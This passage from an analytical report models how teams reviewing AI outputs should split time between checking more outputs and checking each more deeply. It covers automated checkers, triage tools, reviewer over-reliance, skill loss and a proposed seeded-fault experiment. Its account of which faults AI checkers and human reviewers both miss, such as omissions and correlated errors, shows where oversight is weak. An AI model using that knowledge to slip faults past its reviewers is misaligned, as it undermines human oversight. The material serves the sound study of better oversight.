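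The best split of the reviewers' time does not change, because 1 − a scales every plan's result equally. The team with ten hours should still check 155 outputs for 2.86 minutes each, and would find 0.54 faults in addition to the checker's 12. This calculation leaves out the time needed to dismiss false alarms. In 60 other papers, the same checker reported 316 possible mistakes, of which people confirmed 263.

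The best plan does change if the checker tends to leave the faults that people also miss. In the batch where half the faults need one clue and half need two, suppose the checker catches half of each kind. The best plan is still to spend about five minutes on each of 100 outputs, and reviewers catch another 0.45 faults. If the checker instead catches all the one-clue faults and none of the two-clue faults, it still catches half the faults overall, but reviewers following the same plan catch only another 0.26. The best plan is then to review fewer outputs more closely, spending ten minutes on each of 54, which raises the reviewers' catch to 0.32. If people could never see the remaining faults, neither extent nor depth would add anything.

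The errors that software checkers miss follow a pattern. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

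People may be better than AI models at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking clinical notes are especially likely to miss omissions. It cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

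Other studies suggest that people and AI share some of their mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right about the same images as one another (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), and people overlapped less with each model (0.26 to 0.34). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, an AI reviewer matched 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% matched by a second human.

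Even a weak correlation matters. Suppose a checker catches 60% of faults, reviewers have a depth of 0.44 over all faults, and the correlation between their successes is 0.3. The reviewers' depth on the faults that the checker leaves is then only 0.26, so they add about 40% fewer faults than they would if the checker's misses were random. (The correlation in the image study also covers genuine images, so 0.3 is a rough guide to how much detection overlaps.)

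### A triage tool

When a triage tool chooses the outputs, its recall curve R(e) takes the place of e:

faults caught = F × R(e) × d(t).

The value of another minute now rises with extent at the rate F × R′(e) × d′(t), where R′(e) is the slope of the recall curve. With random selection, the slope is one everywhere. With a good tool, it is steep over the flagged outputs and nearly flat over the rest.

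Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and these contain 14 of the 20 faults. Reviewers spend five minutes on each output they check, and the simple detection curve applies. The table shows how many more faults they would catch if they spent a sixth minute on each.

| Outputs reviewed | Gain from a sixth minute, random selection | Gain from a sixth minute, flagged outputs first |
|---|---|---|
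| 100 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

With random selection, reviewing 200 outputs instead of 100 doubles the value of a sixth minute on each. With the tool, it raises that value by only about 5%, because the second hundred outputs are unflagged and contain 0.67 faults on average. The sixth minute then takes 200 minutes of reviewer time in total instead of 100 and catches almost nothing extra. Extent and depth are still complements, but the effect is too small to matter when planning a day's work.

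With the tool, the best plan is to review fewer outputs and spend longer on each. If the team has ten hours in total and needs one minute of orientation per output, it should check each of the 100 flagged outputs for five minutes, which catches 8.8 faults. If it kept its old plan of checking 155 outputs for 2.86 minutes each and used the tool only to put flagged outputs first, it would catch 6.3.

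With the tool, a larger budget should also go to depth. When the team picked outputs at random, it did best to spend extra hours reviewing more outputs at the same depth. If it has the tool and twenty hours, it should spend eleven minutes on each flagged output, which catches 12.4 faults. It should open an unflagged output only after it has spent about 18 minutes on every flagged one, which would take almost 32 hours.

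The search theory that Lijo draws on explains this. An optimal search covers only the places where the target is likely enough to be, and leaves the same chance in each that the target is there but was missed. If orientation took no time, the team would check a flagged output until the expected number of undetected faults in it had dropped from 0.14 to 0.0067, the figure for an unflagged output, which would take about 15 minutes. Because getting oriented in a new output takes a minute, it is worth spending about three minutes longer on each flagged one. The calculation ignores the tool's blind spots, so the team still needs to set aside time to review a random sample of unflagged outputs.

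You's scaling law need not contradict this, although broad screening and careful verification make each other more valuable under it. Software does the screening and people do the verification, so if software screens more records and people check the same number, human extent (the share of records people check) falls. The law also has no variable for depth.

You's model does not allow for longer checks revealing more. If they did, checking more records would still make it more worthwhile to check each one thoroughly. But this effect would weaken as the number of checks grew, because the most promising records come first, which is also why the recall curve flattens.

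### A reviewer who sees the tool's findings

A separate checker adds its catches to the reviewer's. If the reviewer sees its findings, depth depends on both kinds of evidence at once. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model this with signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a noisy measurement. The reviewer rejects an output when the evidence of an error passes a threshold, and the threshold keeps the share of sound outputs rejected at a fixed false-alarm rate. Sensitivity s measures how far apart faulty and sound outputs look. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add:

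s² = baseline + human skill + checker.

The baseline is what someone without the relevant training would notice. The chance of finding an error is Φ(s − z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z depends on the false-alarm rate (1.645 at 5%). In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, the baseline contributes 0.25, human skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25.

| Evidence available | Errors found without human skill | Errors found with human skill |
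|---|---|---|
| No checker | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Checker | 81.7% | 91.1% |

Human skill adds 37 percentage points without the checker and 9 with it. The two are substitutes, meaning that a better checker lowers the gain from an extra unit of skill. This holds whenever

s² − z × s + 1 > 0,

which is always true if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. It is also true at any lower rate if the checker and the baseline evidence together find at least half of the errors.

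With a strict limit on false alarms and a weak checker, the relation can reverse, so that the checker increases the gain from skill. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one unit of skill raises detection by 8 percentage points without a checker, from 3.4% to 11.3%. With a weak checker that also contributes one unit, the same skill raises detection by 9 points, from 11.3% to 20.4%. This happens because the strict limit requires a high threshold, which skill or the checker alone seldom passes.

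In this model, the number of inspection steps multiplies the contribution of human skill, so longer checking has the same effect as greater skill. When skill and the checker are substitutes, a better checker therefore reduces how much another minute adds to depth. Extent multiplies that smaller gain, so extent and depth remain complements, but more weakly, much as with a separate checker.

### Evidence that the reviewer already has

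Gan and Gan assume that the person and the checker have independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a person and an AI each see some of a common pool of cues, and λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who combined the AI's recommendation perfectly with their own cues would never do worse with it than without it, but would gain less from it as λ rose.

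Amin and colleagues then consider a person who treats the AI's view as independent confirmation and so counts the shared cues twice. Let τ_H be the precision of the person's information, τ_A that of the AI's, and τ_0 that of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is the inverse of variance.) The person's expected squared error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) alone. With the AI's recommendation it is

1/S + 2λτ_A/S², where S = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

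If λ is below one half, the recommendation always helps. If λ is above one half, it helps only when

τ_A > (2λ − 1) × (τ_0 + τ_H).

For example, when τ_0 and τ_H are 1 and λ is 0.6, a person working alone has an error of 0.5. Help from a weak AI with a precision of 0.2 raises the error to 0.504. Help from an AI as precise as the person lowers it to 0.467, and would lower it to 0.444 if the person used the AI perfectly. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.2, the AI alone does better than the person it assists.

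The threshold rises with τ_H, so a reviewer who already knows more needs a stronger tool before its advice helps. This may partly explain why practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study no longer gained from the AI's quotations and did worse with its full report, although the study did not measure overlap. For a team in this position, assistance lowers depth, and the loss grows with the number of outputs people review with the tool. The exact thresholds may not apply to review, since the model concerns estimates of a quantity and a reviewer usually has to accept or reject an output.

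Amin and colleagues also give an example in which a person and an AI make each other more valuable. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, using independent evidence, each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two. If doctors treat only when they are fairly sure, either flag alone is nearly useless. This is another case of Gan and Gan's exception, because the threshold for acting is high and each piece of evidence is weak on its own.

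### Saved time, busy reviewers and lost practice

Some tools make review both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant cut the time per requirement by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6.0%. With that assistant, a team could review a third more cases in the same hours without losing accuracy.

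Extent and depth would then rise together, but this would not show that they are complements. The tool in effect enlarges the attention budget, so a team can increase both even if neither makes the other more valuable. If over-reliance on the tool cuts depth by a quarter, the same saving brings no benefit, because reading a third more outputs only makes up for the loss.

The premise that depth does not depend on extent is harder to replace with a formula. Reviewers with a long queue might rely on the tool's verdict and gain little from extra time. When extent doubles, another minute per output covers twice as many faults, so it catches fewer in total only if it adds less than half as much depth as before. In the example with random selection, a sixth minute on each of 100 outputs adds 6.7 percentage points of depth and catches 0.13 faults. If reviewers with 200 outputs mostly accepted the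 tool's verdict, and the sixth minute added only 2 points, it would catch 0.08 faults, and extent and depth would be substitutes.

Using a tool can also weaken reviewers' own skills over months. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that decides how much unaided practice to pay for, and the better its checker, the less practice it keeps. While the checker works, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the most informative checker and 86.8% with the least informative one. But when the checker first fails after a long period of working, reviewers find only 21.5% of errors if they had the most informative checker, compared with 75.0% if they had the least informative one. If an organisation relies on a checker to flag a few outputs for deep review, an outage could therefore leave reviewers without the flags and much less able to find errors in the outputs they do review.

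Those figures come from a simulation, but Gan and Gan also cite a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might explain some of the fall.

### An experiment with seeded faults

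No published study appears to vary extent, depth and tool support separately. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

Jain and colleagues come closest, since they combined triage by AI confidence with nine forms of assistance. Raters in that part of the study judged 611 sentences so that the researchers could move the confidence cut-off afterwards, and the final cut-off left 280 of them to people. But moving the cut-off changes only which verdicts count, not how many sentences a rater judges or how long each one takes. Lijo held the amount of checking fixed, but the reviewer was an AI.

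There is also field data from before AI agents wrote much code. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier analysis of the Qt software project and extended it to Google Chrome. Its measures included changes approved only by their author, which roughly indicate a lack of extent, and reviews faster than 200 lines an hour or without discussion, which suggest a lack of depth. The results were unstable, and statistical models explained later defects as well or better without the review measures. A further analysis found no direct link between these measures and defects.

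This is a reason not to assume that more recorded review means fewer faults, but it is a poor test of whether extent and depth are complements. The regressions added up the effects of the measures instead of testing whether one changed the effect of another. Changes without discussion were also more common in files that already had many defects. Chrome required a review of every change, so extent can hardly have varied there.

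A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several conditions, could answer the question. Researchers would prepare batches of 80 outputs, with eight seeded faults in each batch. They would randomly assign each reviewer 20 or 40 outputs, three or six minutes per output, and no tool, a triage tool or an assistance tool. Total hours must differ between groups, because a fixed budget would force reviewers to examine fewer outputs whenever they spent longer on each one. On the simple detection curve, reviewers with no tool and a random selection of outputs should catch the following numbers of faults.

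| Outputs reviewed | Three minutes each | Six minutes each | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Complementarity predicts a larger gain in the second row than in the first. A reasonably precise finding that the gain was no larger for 40 outputs than for 20 would refute complementarity under those conditions. The extra three minutes should add about 25 points of depth at 20 outputs, so the prediction would fail if they added 12 points or fewer at 40. The researchers would have to compare numbers of faults, not percentages, because the product e × d predicts no interaction in percentage terms. If the prediction held without a tool and failed with one, the tool would be the likely cause.

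Suppose the triage tool puts six of the eight faults in the first 20 outputs and one in the next 20. With the extra time, reviewers should then catch 1.5 more faults if they review 20 outputs and 1.7 more if they review 40, so the interaction would be half as large as without the tool. If reviewers were equally able, about 88 sessions for each combination of extent and time would give an 80% chance of detecting the interaction without a tool. Showing that triage halves the interaction would take about 1,100 sessions per combination. Putting more faults in each batch would reduce the number of sessions needed, but people find a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the results would apply less well to ordinary work.

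Every group needs the same mix of faults, because an AI reviewer may catch some kinds more often than others. The one in Lijo's experiment corrected 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company's accounts, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The researchers should also know which faults the tool misses, and include omissions among them, to see whether human reviewers catch those faults. They would have to count false alarms too.

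Researchers could use Gan and Gan's measure of sensitivity, s, to test whether the checker's evidence overlaps with the reviewers'. They would measure s for the checker alone, the reviewers alone, and the reviewers with the checker. If the evidence is independent and reviewers use all of it, s² for the combination equals the sum of the two separate s² values. A shortfall means that the evidence overlaps or that reviewers do not use it fully, for instance because they defer to the tool. With 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, the standard error of s is about 0.25, so the test could detect a large shortfall but not a small one.

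A single session can show fatigue but not habituation or lost skill. To study those effects, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing each team without it. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether practice prevents the decline.
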